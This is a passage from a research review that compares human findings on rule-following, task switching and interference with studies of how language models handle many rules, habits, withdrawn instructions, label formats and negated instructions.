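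They interpret this last gap as a sign that a problem beyond the model's ability uses up more of its spare capacity. The evidence for that is thin. With 272 successes and 143 failures, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so the gap is less than two standard errors. The idea of used-up capacity also needs care, because a hard problem may tire a person but doesn't change a language model's weights. It changes the text, which now contains thousands of tokens about mathematics between the user's remark and the trigger.

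### Why reliable rules fail together

In the human experiments, people usually apply one rule at a time. A request to a language model may contain dozens of rules that all apply to the same answer. Suppose the model follows each rule with probability *p*, and that breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The probability that it follows all *n* rules is then:

joint success = *p*ⁿ

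If a model has an independent 98% chance of following each of 50 rules, its chance of following all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Almost two thirds of its answers would break at least one rule. A small improvement in reliability makes a large difference here, since 99.8% per rule would raise the chance of following all 50 to about 90%.

The 36% figure also depends on failures being independent. With fifty rules and a 2% failure rate for each, an answer breaks one rule on average. The share of answers that follow every rule could then range from zero, if each answer broke exactly one rule, to 98%, if all the failures fell in the same 2% of answers.

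Real results can come close to the independent case. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten compatible formatting rules and checked the answers with a program. With ten rules, GPT-4o followed each one about 85% of the time. If success on each rule were independent, it would follow all ten 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the time, and it did so 21% of the time. This result depends on the method of checking, since the figure was 66% when GPT-4o, rather than the program, checked the answers.

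*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) directly tested whether failures on different rules are independent, using 15 models and 36 kinds of rule. The correlation between failures on two rules averaged only 0.07. The highest correlations, about 0.5, were between rules that depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

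However, this calculation has to be done separately for each model. Vasileva reports that, across all 15 models, answers to prompts with eight rules followed each rule about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If following one rule were independent of following the others, the second figure would be below 0.1%. The difference probably comes mostly from averaging strong models with weak ones, but some models also tended to succeed or fail completely. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 22.4% of individual rules and gave a fully correct answer to 22.4% of prompts. Vasileva notes that it and some other models used much of their output allowance on reasoning, which can leave no room for the answer. A missing answer breaks every rule at once, so it reveals little about how many rules a model can follow.

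### Where the decline begins

The calculation also assumes that models follow each rule just as reliably when a prompt contains more rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) provides a way to check this. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, such as one requiring an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

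| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a perfect essay 94% of the time with 10 rules and 24% of the time with 40. If it had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, the second figure would have been 0.94⁴, or about 78%. The prediction should be even higher, because the added rules were mostly the easier kind. The models therefore became less reliable on individual rules as the number of rules grew, and these failures compounded because a perfect essay has to follow every rule. None of the five models wrote a perfect essay with 120 or 160 rules.

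Part of this decline may come from conflict between the rules. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that longer lists of instructions contain more conflict, which helps explain why models do worse with them. Rules can make each other harder to follow even when it is possible to satisfy them all. For instance, each word that a short essay must include leaves less room for the others. In a programming example from Kutomanov, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a limit on line length 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five other style rules.

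Kutomanov therefore designed a task in which the rules cannot conflict. The model receives a meaningless list of words and a table of replacements, and has to copy the list, making the replacements as it goes. Each replacement is right or wrong regardless of the others. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. By the earlier calculation, a list that used each of 37 rules once would be entirely correct only about 15% of the time.

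This capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules when every word in the list needed replacing. Replacements also became less reliable later in the answer. Beyond a certain point, each doubling of a word's position in the list divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14, which would reduce a success rate of 99.9% to 98.6%. Kutomanov suggests the growing distance from the table of rules may be the cause, but did not test this.

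In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested the largest numbers of instructions, but on a simpler task. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. With 500 words, the best model included only 68%. As the number of words grew, some reasoning models, such as o3, stayed almost perfect up to a certain point and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. Models were also more likely to miss words late in the list, especially when it had 150 to 200 words.

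Those figures are now out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test with newer models and had to expand the list to 10,000 words to find their limits. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, though 99% of 5,000 still leaves about 50 words missing. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at that length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half with a list of 2,000. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems and ran only 92 requests on GPT-5.5, but the gain is too large to be noise. The test still measures only whether a model includes the required words.

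Other kinds of rules are still difficult for 2026 models. In Vasileva's experiments, GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, but fewer than half of its answers were fully correct once a prompt contained seven rules. Those rules included exact paragraph counts, bans on a letter, and sentences that had to state their own length. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) is a benchmark that spreads its requirements over several turns of a conversation. Models satisfied 37.5% of the individual requirements that a program could check, and only two models, both Gemini, satisfied more than half. The models satisfied 90.6% of requirements such as keeping to a persona or a topic.

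### Limits of different shapes

Vasileva points out that a ceiling of five or six rules is close to the limits Miller and Cowan proposed for people, but doesn't claim a shared mechanism. The match is probably a coincidence, because the ceiling depends on which rules are chosen and on counting only fully correct answers. The same GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report. Human capacity also varies with the material, mainly because people can group familiar items into larger units, but grouping would not let a person keep 5,000 unrelated words ready to use after one reading.

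The list stays in the prompt, so models don't have to keep the words ready, but they have difficulty using the right part of it at the right time. A rule requiring a particular word is satisfied once the model writes that word, almost anywhere in the report, while a rule about the number of words or the length of every sentence applies until the answer ends. Vasileva found that as the number of rules grew, reliability fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about individual words. This difference only loosely resembles the one between watching for "tortoise" and watching for "tor", because it concerns how long a rule needs attention rather than whether the main task already supplies the cue.

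People and models match more closely in how the arrangement of rules affects them. *LIFT* (2026) tested documents in which each section has its own requirements. When the number of requirements per section stayed the same, adding more elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on leading models such as GPT-5.5. Bhandari and Duncan likewise found that, in people, extra rules caused neglect only in the part of the task they belonged to. This similarity in conditions depends on the model, since smaller models such as GPT-5 nano did get worse when other sections contained more requirements.

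Failures persist in both people and models. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a prompt as solved if any attempt followed every rule. The extra attempts raised the share of prompts solved by only about two fifths as much as they would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts each time. People who neglect a rule also tend to keep neglecting it after the first few trials. But their persistence develops while they perform the task, whereas the models started each attempt afresh from the same text.

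Planning has helped people more than models so far. When Vasileva asked three models to plan before answering, the number of rules they could follow did not consistently increase. But these were general plans for an answer, whereas an if-then plan ties one action to one cue. A fairer test would restate the rule about the song as "after the last line of the summary, write 'Peace!' and stop". Researchers would compare this with an equally clear instruction that names no cue, such as "the last word of the whole answer must be 'Peace!'", to tell whether any benefit came from the if-then form or from clearer wording.

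In people, load weakens both the intended response and the unwanted one. These experiments also don't show whether it does the same in models, because they measure whether a model follows a rule when it should, but not whether the rule interferes beforehand. Researchers could find out by adding load to the test with dax and wug, for example by including rules for 20 more invented words. If a model became less accurate on starred words and also showed less interference before the star, a single limit on readiness could explain both. If accuracy fell while the interference stayed the same or grew, the rule would still be influencing the model's answers, and the load would have made it harder to use the rule at the right time.

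## Competition from habits and from earlier instructions

A new instruction also competes with habits and earlier instructions. Someone driving abroad may know which side of the road to use and still drift towards the other, and someone who has just changed a password may type the old one. Language models can make similar mistakes. Training gives them strong tendencies, such as answering questions correctly, and a long conversation leaves old requests in the prompt after the user has dropped them.

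### Reading the word instead of naming the colour

The Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink, is the classic test of a habit against an instruction. Literate adults read words without meaning to, so a word that names a different colour interferes with the answer. A rule waiting to be applied causes a similar congruency effect, but in the Stroop task the competing response comes from years of practice.

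In the text version of this task, conflict lowered the accuracy of the 54 models far more than that of people. Hou and colleagues found that most of the models' errors consisted of answering with the word itself, which models did on 37.6% of conflicting items and people did on 4.2%.

It is unclear whether these models understood the task but made occasional mistakes, as people do. A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated the word would score 100% when word and colour matched and 0% when they conflicted. The models' average of 55.5% on conflicting items could come from some models doing the wrong task throughout, from many models making occasional mistakes, or from both. Hou and colleagues checked which models could answer the matching items, but a model can pass that check by reading the word.

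The gap between models and people is much smaller among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Conflict reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points more across all 54 models than it did in people, but by only 4.3 points more in these nine. The uncertainty range for that figure runs from 3 points below the human effect to 14 points above it, and only three of the nine showed a larger effect than people. These nine models also answered with the word itself 8.9 points more often than people did, a difference that came from four of them.

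The large models did better than people on another test of control, which required responding to one colour word and withholding a response to another. None of the nine models ever responded to the second word, while people responded to it on 21% of the trials where it appeared. But people had to respond quickly, and much of their difficulty is in stopping a movement they have already begun to prepare.

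### When a prompt redefines a familiar word

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* uses the log-probability margin to look for habits too weak to change the answer. In the prompt that defines "doctor" as "forest", the model has to give a word related to "doctor", so the margin compares the target, "forest", with the familiar answer, "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class". The interference is the difference between the two margins:

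interference = margin with the neutral word − margin with the familiar word

For a small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.75. The margins are natural logarithms, so the correct answer, "forest", was about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" with "class" and still about 3,000 times as likely with "doctor".

That example is unusually large. The study tested 11 base or instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 176 words, each in four kinds of prompt. Average interference was positive in all 11 models but ranged only from 1.31 to 2.71, and about a fifth of the individual prompts showed no interference or a small advantage for the familiar word. Larger models and instruction-tuned models had less interference.

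Interference also varied with the kind of redefinition. It averaged 3.97 for arbitrary redefinitions, such as "doctor" to "forest", and only 1.16 when a word was redefined as its opposite, such as "small" to "big", even though opposites match the Stroop task most closely. The prompts for opposites asked for a synonym rather than a related word, which may explain some of the difference.

Interference grew with the strength of the habit for every kind of redefinition except opposites. For each extra unit by which a model preferred the familiar answer in an ordinary prompt, interference rose by 0.15 to 0.20 units. Stronger habits therefore increase interference in models, as they do in people, for most redefinitions but not for opposites, which most resemble the human task.

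A second experiment tested which internal activity could undo the interference. The researcher copied activity from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one at up to three words: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the later question. The measure was the share of the lost margin that came back:

recovery = (margin after copying − margin with conflict) / (margin without conflict − margin with conflict)

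Recovery is 0 if copying made no difference and 1 if it restored the whole margin. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, average recovery was between 0.92 and 1.06 when activity was copied at all three words, and between 0.59 and 0.89 when it was copied at the best two.

Some of this is unsurprising, because the two prompts have different words in the first and third places, and copying activity there in an early layer is close to swapping the words. The result at the new meaning is more informative because that word is the same in both prompts. When the researcher copied the activity at that word from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases tested, and on average the margin was worse than with no copying.

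Both the matching and the mismatched activity made the familiar answer less likely, but only the matching activity left the new meaning likely enough to restore the margin. However, the mismatched activity usually came from an item with a different target word, so it may have carried the wrong word as well as the wrong link. The experiment also used only opposites, so it cannot explain why stronger habits interfere more in the other kinds of redefinition.

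### Doing the familiar task anyway

An instruction can also conflict with a whole task that a model has learned to do. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models three familiar tasks with a twist. The models had to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. The measure was how often a model gave the usual answer anyway:

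failure rate = p(usual answer under the unusual instruction | correct answer under the usual instruction)

The condition on the right excludes problems that the model cannot solve, because a model might otherwise appear to follow the unusual instruction by making a mistake. The table shows failure rates in percent on one data set for each task, averaged over three wordings.

| Parameters | Choose a wrong answer (reading test) | Give the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
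| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 96 | 94 | 61 |
| 2 billion | 98 | 84 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 81 | 37 | 20 |
| 9 billion | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 27 billion | 4 | 9 | 18 |

When told to give a wrong answer on the reading test, the smallest models almost always gave the correct one anyway, while the largest rarely did. On this set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest model reverted to the usual answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model. The 61% in the same column is a rough figure because the smallest model could solve only about 16 of the 180 problems in the first place.

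The middle-sized models' failure rates depended heavily on wording. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so the rate must have been below 10% for one wording and above 80% for another. A habit of fixed strength could explain this range only if some wordings set up the new task far better than others.

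The models may also have failed for a reason other than habit. They answered without reasoning first, and in the multiple-choice task the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the four letters at the start of the answer. To choose a wrong option reliably, a model has to work out the right one and then avoid it before producing a single token, and a small model might be unable to do both at once. Farajidizaji and Raina note that their measures show when models fail but not why.

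The effect of size here seems to contradict the results of Su and colleagues, who found that larger Qwen3 models were worse at ignoring stray remarks that looked like instructions. Larger models may respond more strongly to anything in the prompt that looks like an instruction, which would explain both why they override their habits more easily and why they are easier to distract. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different generations of models and very different tasks.

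*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that covers many smaller habits. It starts from conventions that people follow when they write example answers for training models, and its questions require the opposite. A model might have to write a program without comments, give ten pieces of advice without a list or a paragraph break, or answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. The test has 1,012 questions of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese, and other language models mark the answers.

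On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, GPT-5 74% and GPT-4.1 50%, all models from 2025 or earlier. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 40%. It ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of ordinary formatting instructions, but fifteenth on this test. Evidently, a model that does well on common instructions won't necessarily do well on unusual ones.

The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54%. Reasoning raised its score for giving deliberately wrong answers from 22% to 58% in English, and from 20% to 95% in Chinese. But it lowered the English score on questions that contain a mistake from 35% to 6%. One of these questions describes two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and asks how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good response would point out that none of them is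 correct.

That last category tests whether the model notices for itself that a question is faulty, not whether it follows an instruction to depart from a habit. Another category requires exact numbers of typing errors, so it partly tests counting. The scores on deliberately wrong answers are therefore better evidence about habits than the overall scores.

### Switching from one task to another

A habit can also be very recent. When people alternate between two simple tasks, they are slower and less accurate just after a change, even if they know both tasks well. In a version of this experiment in *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026), people see a digit and judge either whether it is greater than five or whether it is odd. A triangle or a circle appears 250 or 750 milliseconds beforehand to show which judgement to make. The standard measure is:

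switch cost = response time when the task changes − response time when it repeats

In the game-like task of *Gearshift Fellowship* (2025), the picture of a car showed which feature of a code mattered. After a switch to a different feature, people took 525 milliseconds longer to respond and were 14 percentage points less accurate. Both effects are usually smaller in simpler tasks. Performance dropped more in people who reported more stress, mostly because they applied the outdated rule more often.

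Psychologists have two main explanations for switch costs, and both may be right. One is that people need time to set up the new task, and the other is that the old task lingers in mind. Some of the switch cost remains even when people have plenty of warning. The second explanation also predicts, surprisingly, that switching from an unfamiliar task to a familiar one can produce a larger switch cost than the reverse, because people have to hold the unfamiliar task in mind more firmly and it takes longer to fade.

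People also seem to suppress a task when they leave it. They respond more slowly on the last task in the sequence A, B, A than in C, B, A, as if the suppression of A had not worn off. The basic cost of switching is less specific to a change of task. In experiments with two cues for each task, people slowed down when the cue changed even though the task stayed the same, and this slowing accounted for nearly all of the apparent switch cost.

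*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, put a series of questions and correct answers from one task into a conversation, then asked a question from another task. The table shows the change in accuracy on algebra questions after six such exchanges, as a percentage of the model's accuracy with no earlier conversation.

| Earlier conversation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
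| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More algebra | +16 | 0 | −1 | +33 |
| Summaries of news | −10 | −8 | −19 | −23 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +2 | −9 | −13 | +12 |
| Questions about tweets | −14 | −8 | −12 | −8 |

Most task changes lowered accuracy, but a few raised it, and several of the figures are imprecise. When the final question was about the sentiment of a film review, the earlier task usually made little difference. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how different the two tasks were and how accuracy changed.

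These figures use an empty conversation as the baseline, so they are not switch costs in the human sense. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which extends this work to models that also process images, comes closer by comparing a history from a different task with a history from the same task. By that measure, Mistral was about 42% less accurate on algebra after news summaries than after more algebra. But more than half of that gap comes from the benefit of seeing other algebra questions with their answers. People switching between two tasks they know well learn much less from a repetition, so a "switch cost" in a model may largely be the loss of useful examples.

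Researchers could instead look for the more distinctive human patterns. For example, they could give a model a series of reviews with instructions to report the opposite sentiment, then ask for the true sentiment, and compare the loss of margin with the loss when the tasks come in the reverse order. If the margin fell more on returning to the familiar task, the model would resemble people in a way that the loss of useful examples does not obviously predict.

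### Old facts that crowd out new ones

Suppose a colleague moves from the second floor to the fourth. For a while you may go to the second floor by mistake because the old information disrupts the new, which psychologists call proactive interference. Later you may struggle to remember where the colleague used to sit because the new information disrupts the old, which is called retroactive interference.

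In people, proactive interference tends to level off once several outdated items have built up. Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) attributed this to people breaking the old link before forming a new one.

Language models showed no such levelling off in the experiments of Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*. The models read a stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock". There were 46 categories, and each received between 3 and 400 values in turn. At the end, the model had to give the latest value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of values:

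accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of values per category)

This means that a model's score fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubled. For example, a hypothetical model that scored 90% with 10 values and 75% with 20 would score 60% with 40. Many models' scores eventually fell to almost zero. Scores declined more slowly for larger models, but the maximum prompt length a model could accept made no difference.

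A longer list also means more text to search, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the list the same length and changed only the number of categories to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46, which length alone cannot explain. The errors also suggest interference, because they were mostly earlier values from the right category. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the latest one, but with many updates they also gave much older values and some that had never appeared.

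Telling models to forget the old values hardly helped. With 100 values per category, it improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction to forget. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented reply, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values as it had with 30 to 45 values and no break.

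People and models behave alike in that both confuse old values with new ones, but the confusion grows differently and responds to different remedies. People, for example, can make use of an instruction to forget. The comparison is indirect because the human findings come from other experiments, and Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used similar streams but asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Models averaged about 94% accuracy on both questions when each category had three values, but with 300 values they averaged 25% on the first and 3% on the latest. All 39 models with complete results did better overall on the first value, so old information disrupted new information more than new disrupted old. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, although long practice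 with the old material can reverse it.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens have an advantage because more tokens come after them and can draw on them, but they did not test this by examining the models' attention. Their results also show that the bias can be very small in a transformer. They scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, which has a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones.

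At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones. Another OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini, also scored 22 for latest values. A model would get that score if it answered perfectly with three values per category and got everything wrong with ten or more. Interference that builds up gradually would be unlikely to cause such a sudden collapse in two strong models. They may have had trouble producing the list of answers, since 42% of all errors on latest values were failures to give any value. The direction of the bias is probably real, since it appeared in every model, but scores like these exaggerate its size.

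The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Chattaraj and Raj found that larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling latest ones. They think this is because they tested more models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of the sizes they used for commercial models are also estimates, which makes any relation between size and recall harder to detect.

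### Instructions that no longer apply

These experiments use facts, such as "Visual art: Pollock", that the model only has to remember. With a withdrawn instruction, the model has to stop doing something, and the user can say outright that the instruction no longer applies. The two might produce the same kind of interference, but testing this would require a matched comparison. Researchers could present the same pairs as facts ("the code for dax is left") and as rules ("answer left to dax"), replace each pair equally often, and see whether accuracy falls at the same rate.

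*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on instructions in recent models. It uses 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and software tool use. In one task, the model must calculate the cost of some bags. The user asks for four bags, then suggests two instead, and either accepts or rejects that change, depending on the version. In another version, the user only asks clarifying questions about the number of bags. The table shows average accuracy for eight models, in percent.

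| Version | Whole task in one message | Task spread over several messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interruption | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Clarification only | – | 51.0 |
| Change suggested and accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Change suggested and rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |

By far the largest loss came from spreading the task over several messages. One likely reason, described in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), is that models settle on an interpretation before they have all the details and then have difficulty abandoning it. If so, the competition comes from the model's own earlier answers as well as from the user's instructions.

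A rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points, even though the task had not changed. But clarification alone lowered it by 4.4 points, so more than half of the loss may come from the extra discussion. The remaining 3.6 points are better evidence of interference from the rejected instruction. The new errors support this, because they often included details that the user had rejected or replaced. The single-message results do not control for extra text in this way.

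The losses also varied widely between models. In the single-message version, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 20 points after a rejected suggestion and Qwen3-8B about 19. These two small, older models account for roughly two thirds of the total loss. Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 2 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 1. In conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 3 points from a rejection but 7 from clarification, and nearly all of that 7-point loss was in programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9 points after a rejection in conversation, so recent models can still have this problem.

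In those tasks the user rejects the change as soon as it comes up. An instruction that has been in force for some time may be harder for a model to drop. *StateWise* (2026) describes a failure called revocation inertia, in which a model keeps following a constraint after the user withdraws it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) measured this in an 8-billion-parameter model. When the withdrawal came after a delay, the model went back to the old constraint 1% of the time with two constraints to follow and 40% of the time with eight. Two stronger models never did so in about 600 tests each.

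In people, a memory load removed the interference from new rules, whereas in the small model, extra constraints made an unwanted rule more influential. The situations differ in that the human participants still needed their rules, while the model's user had cancelled one. But the different results make sense if people hold new rules in a limited store, where other material can displace them. Adding constraints to a prompt displaces nothing, and it gives the model more rules to sort into those that still apply and those that don't.

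An obvious remedy is therefore to remove the old instruction from view. *Dead text or binding clause?* found no relapses in 2,968 observations when the constraints were compiled into a ledger, but this left 7% to 11% of the outputs in a form that the researchers' program could not read. Chen and colleagues instead trained models to cope with the full conversation. They gave one copy of a model a single message containing only what the user finally wanted, and trained a second copy to give the same answers from the whole conversation. This raised average accuracy by 10.8 points across four models. The first copy needed no extra training, because the models could already do most of these tasks when nothing in the prompt was out of date.

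## Wording, negation and the limits of where a rule applies

People and language models also misapply instructions that don't conflict with any habit or earlier request. The cause may be the wording, a "not" that rules out one action without naming the right one, or a limit on where the rule applies. In each case, they may read the instruction correctly but still do the wrong thing, or do the right thing more slowly.

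### Pictures, names and categories

Longman and colleagues gave 40 people the same kind of rule in two forms. In some blocks, the instruction screen showed the drawings that people would see later, for example two guitars on the left and two swordfish on the right. In other blocks, it showed only the names of the two items. When the rules came into force, people responded in 689 milliseconds after seeing drawings and 735 after reading names, with about 5% errors in both cases. One table in the paper swaps these two times, but the paper's text says that people were faster after drawings, and the other results fit this.

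The drawings may have helped people recognise the pictures rather than use the rule. Before the rules applied, when people only had to press a fixed key whatever picture appeared, they were already 44 milliseconds faster in the blocks with drawings, nearly as large an advantage as the later 46 milliseconds. The waiting rule also interfered more after drawings (141 milliseconds) than after names (90), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

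Another 40 people read only the names of categories, such as "fruit". They took 875 milliseconds to respond and made errors 9% of the time. One explanation is that they first had to work out which category a drawing belonged to. However, they did about equally well with the more concrete and the more abstract categories, and the drawings differed from those in the first experiment. The clearest result is therefore from the first group, in which the form of the instruction changed people's speed but not their accuracy.

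### One question, three kinds of label

In language models, a change of form can have a much larger effect on the score. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with options labeled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals. The questions and options stayed the same, but the instruction changed to match the labels, for instance "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." The table shows average scores in percent. The first results column is for a standard test with four options per question, and the second is for a harder test with up to ten.

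| Labels | Correct answers, standard test | Answers that used a permitted label, harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 63 | 99 |
| Letters | 42 | 51 |
| Roman numerals | 33 | 44 |

These figures do not show that models know less when the options have letters, because Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right label. A model that replied "1" instead of "A" scored nothing. The 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 got 64% of the standard questions right with numbers and none with letters. Choosing letters at random would have earned it 25%, so it evidently never gave a permitted answer.

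Many of the rejected answers were numerals. When Lim and Lim accepted numerals as well as the label they had asked for, the number of models that gave an acceptable response more than 80% of the time rose from 7 to 13. This looks like a habit overriding a simple instruction. The habit probably comes partly from pretraining, because untuned versions of the models were also sensitive to the labels, and tuning reduced that sensitivity in only half of the comparisons. Including three worked examples in the prompt did not reliably help.

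The problem varied greatly between models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored between 79% and 80% with all three kinds of label, while one Llama model with 70 billion fell from 81% with numbers to 8% with Roman numerals. All the models were open-weight, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Ten versions of one request

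Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested stronger models with smaller changes. They started from the 541 tasks in the formatting test IFEval, such as writing a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words. A language model wrote nine variants of each task. Three reworded the request. Three added a harmless requirement, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line, which did not count towards the score. The last three changed the requirement or the task, for instance to "around 450 words". The researchers then measured how often a model passed every version:

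reliability over *k* versions = share of tasks in which the model passes all *k*

The table shows the results for GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models they tested.

| Versions that GPT-5 had to pass | Tasks passed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original only | 95.9 |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4 |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7 |
| Original and three with an added requirement | 86.5 |
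| All ten | 78.4 |

Rewording accounts for only part of GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4%. Only three of the nine variants were pure rewordings, and GPT-5 lost 5.5 points on those. It lost more on the variants that added harmless requirements.

Small failure rates also compound over ten versions, as they do over many rules. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independent of the others, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). It passed all ten more often than that, so its failures tended to fall on the same tasks. Some tasks seem hard for it however the user phrases them, and its success on others depends on the phrasing.

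A pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B shows how arbitrary some of these failures are. The researchers varied the word limit in 48 tasks in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the answers fail, although any text that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. The model can hardly have misunderstood the looser limit. The slightly different prompt led it to write a different text, which was too long.

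Consistency also differs from average ability. Among the open models, Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on the original tasks but 7th when it had to pass all ten versions.

### People and models given the wrong instruction

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and models the same prompts to check the assumption that people handle variations like these sensibly. Each prompt contained two sentences. Some prompts asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, which was the basic task. Others put an irrelevant remark between the sentences, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long. A third kind asked a different question, such as whether the passage was sports news.

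For the prompts with a different question, the researchers chose sentences for which that question and the basic task had opposite correct answers, so they could tell from a single "yes" or "no" which task someone was doing. Each person saw only one test item before the control items, so they could not learn from earlier test items what the researchers wanted.

People and models reacted to irrelevant remarks in much the same way. When given a remark about the grammar of Middle English, people answered the basic task correctly 79% of the time, and the four models did so between 67% and 83% of the time. People, too, fall back on an obvious task when the instruction makes no sense, although earlier researchers had treated such results as a sign that models do not use instructions as people do.

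When the prompt asked something other than whether the second sentence followed from the first, people answered the question it asked. T0++ and Flan-T5, two models from 2022, mostly still judged whether the second sentence followed. GPT-3.5 did this less, and GPT-4 was closer to people, though not on every prompt. When asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question, but GPT-4 never did.

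These models are now old, and the 27-billion-parameter model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested in 2026 usually followed instructions to depart from a familiar task. The result for people is more lasting. Without it, researchers would still mistake a tendency that people and models share for a difference between them.

### Rules that say what not to do

A basketball coach might tell a player not to shoot from just inside the three-point line. The player then has to work out what to do instead, such as dribble or pass. Baumann and Ruge studied such rules in three experiments with 110 people in the final samples.

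In each block of the first experiment, people saw six nouns, one at a time, between two vertical bars. Each noun appeared near the left bar, in the middle or near the right bar, and its position stood for one of three keys. A green noun meant "press this key", while a red noun meant "do not press this key", which left either of the other two as correct. Four of the nouns then reappeared four times each, in colour but without the bars, and people had to press a correct key each time. At the end of the block, they saw two of the six nouns in white and judged whether each was in its original position.

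People responded more slowly to the red nouns in all three experiments. They also made fewer errors with them, but this means little because guessing would be right two thirds of the time for a red noun and one third for a green one.

The slowdown with negated rules did not shrink reliably over the four uses of each rule, but in the earlier experiments on inferred rules, the disadvantage disappeared after the first trial. Inference alone therefore does not seem to explain why people remain slower with a negated rule.

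One difference is that a red noun left people with two keys to choose from. They switched between these keys less often over the four uses, which suggests that they were settling on one. If choosing were the main problem, the slowdown should have shrunk as they settled. Baumann and Ruge suggest that the forbidden key interfered more and more with the key people had settled on, cancelling out the gain. That is possible, but the two opposing changes would have to balance in all three experiments.

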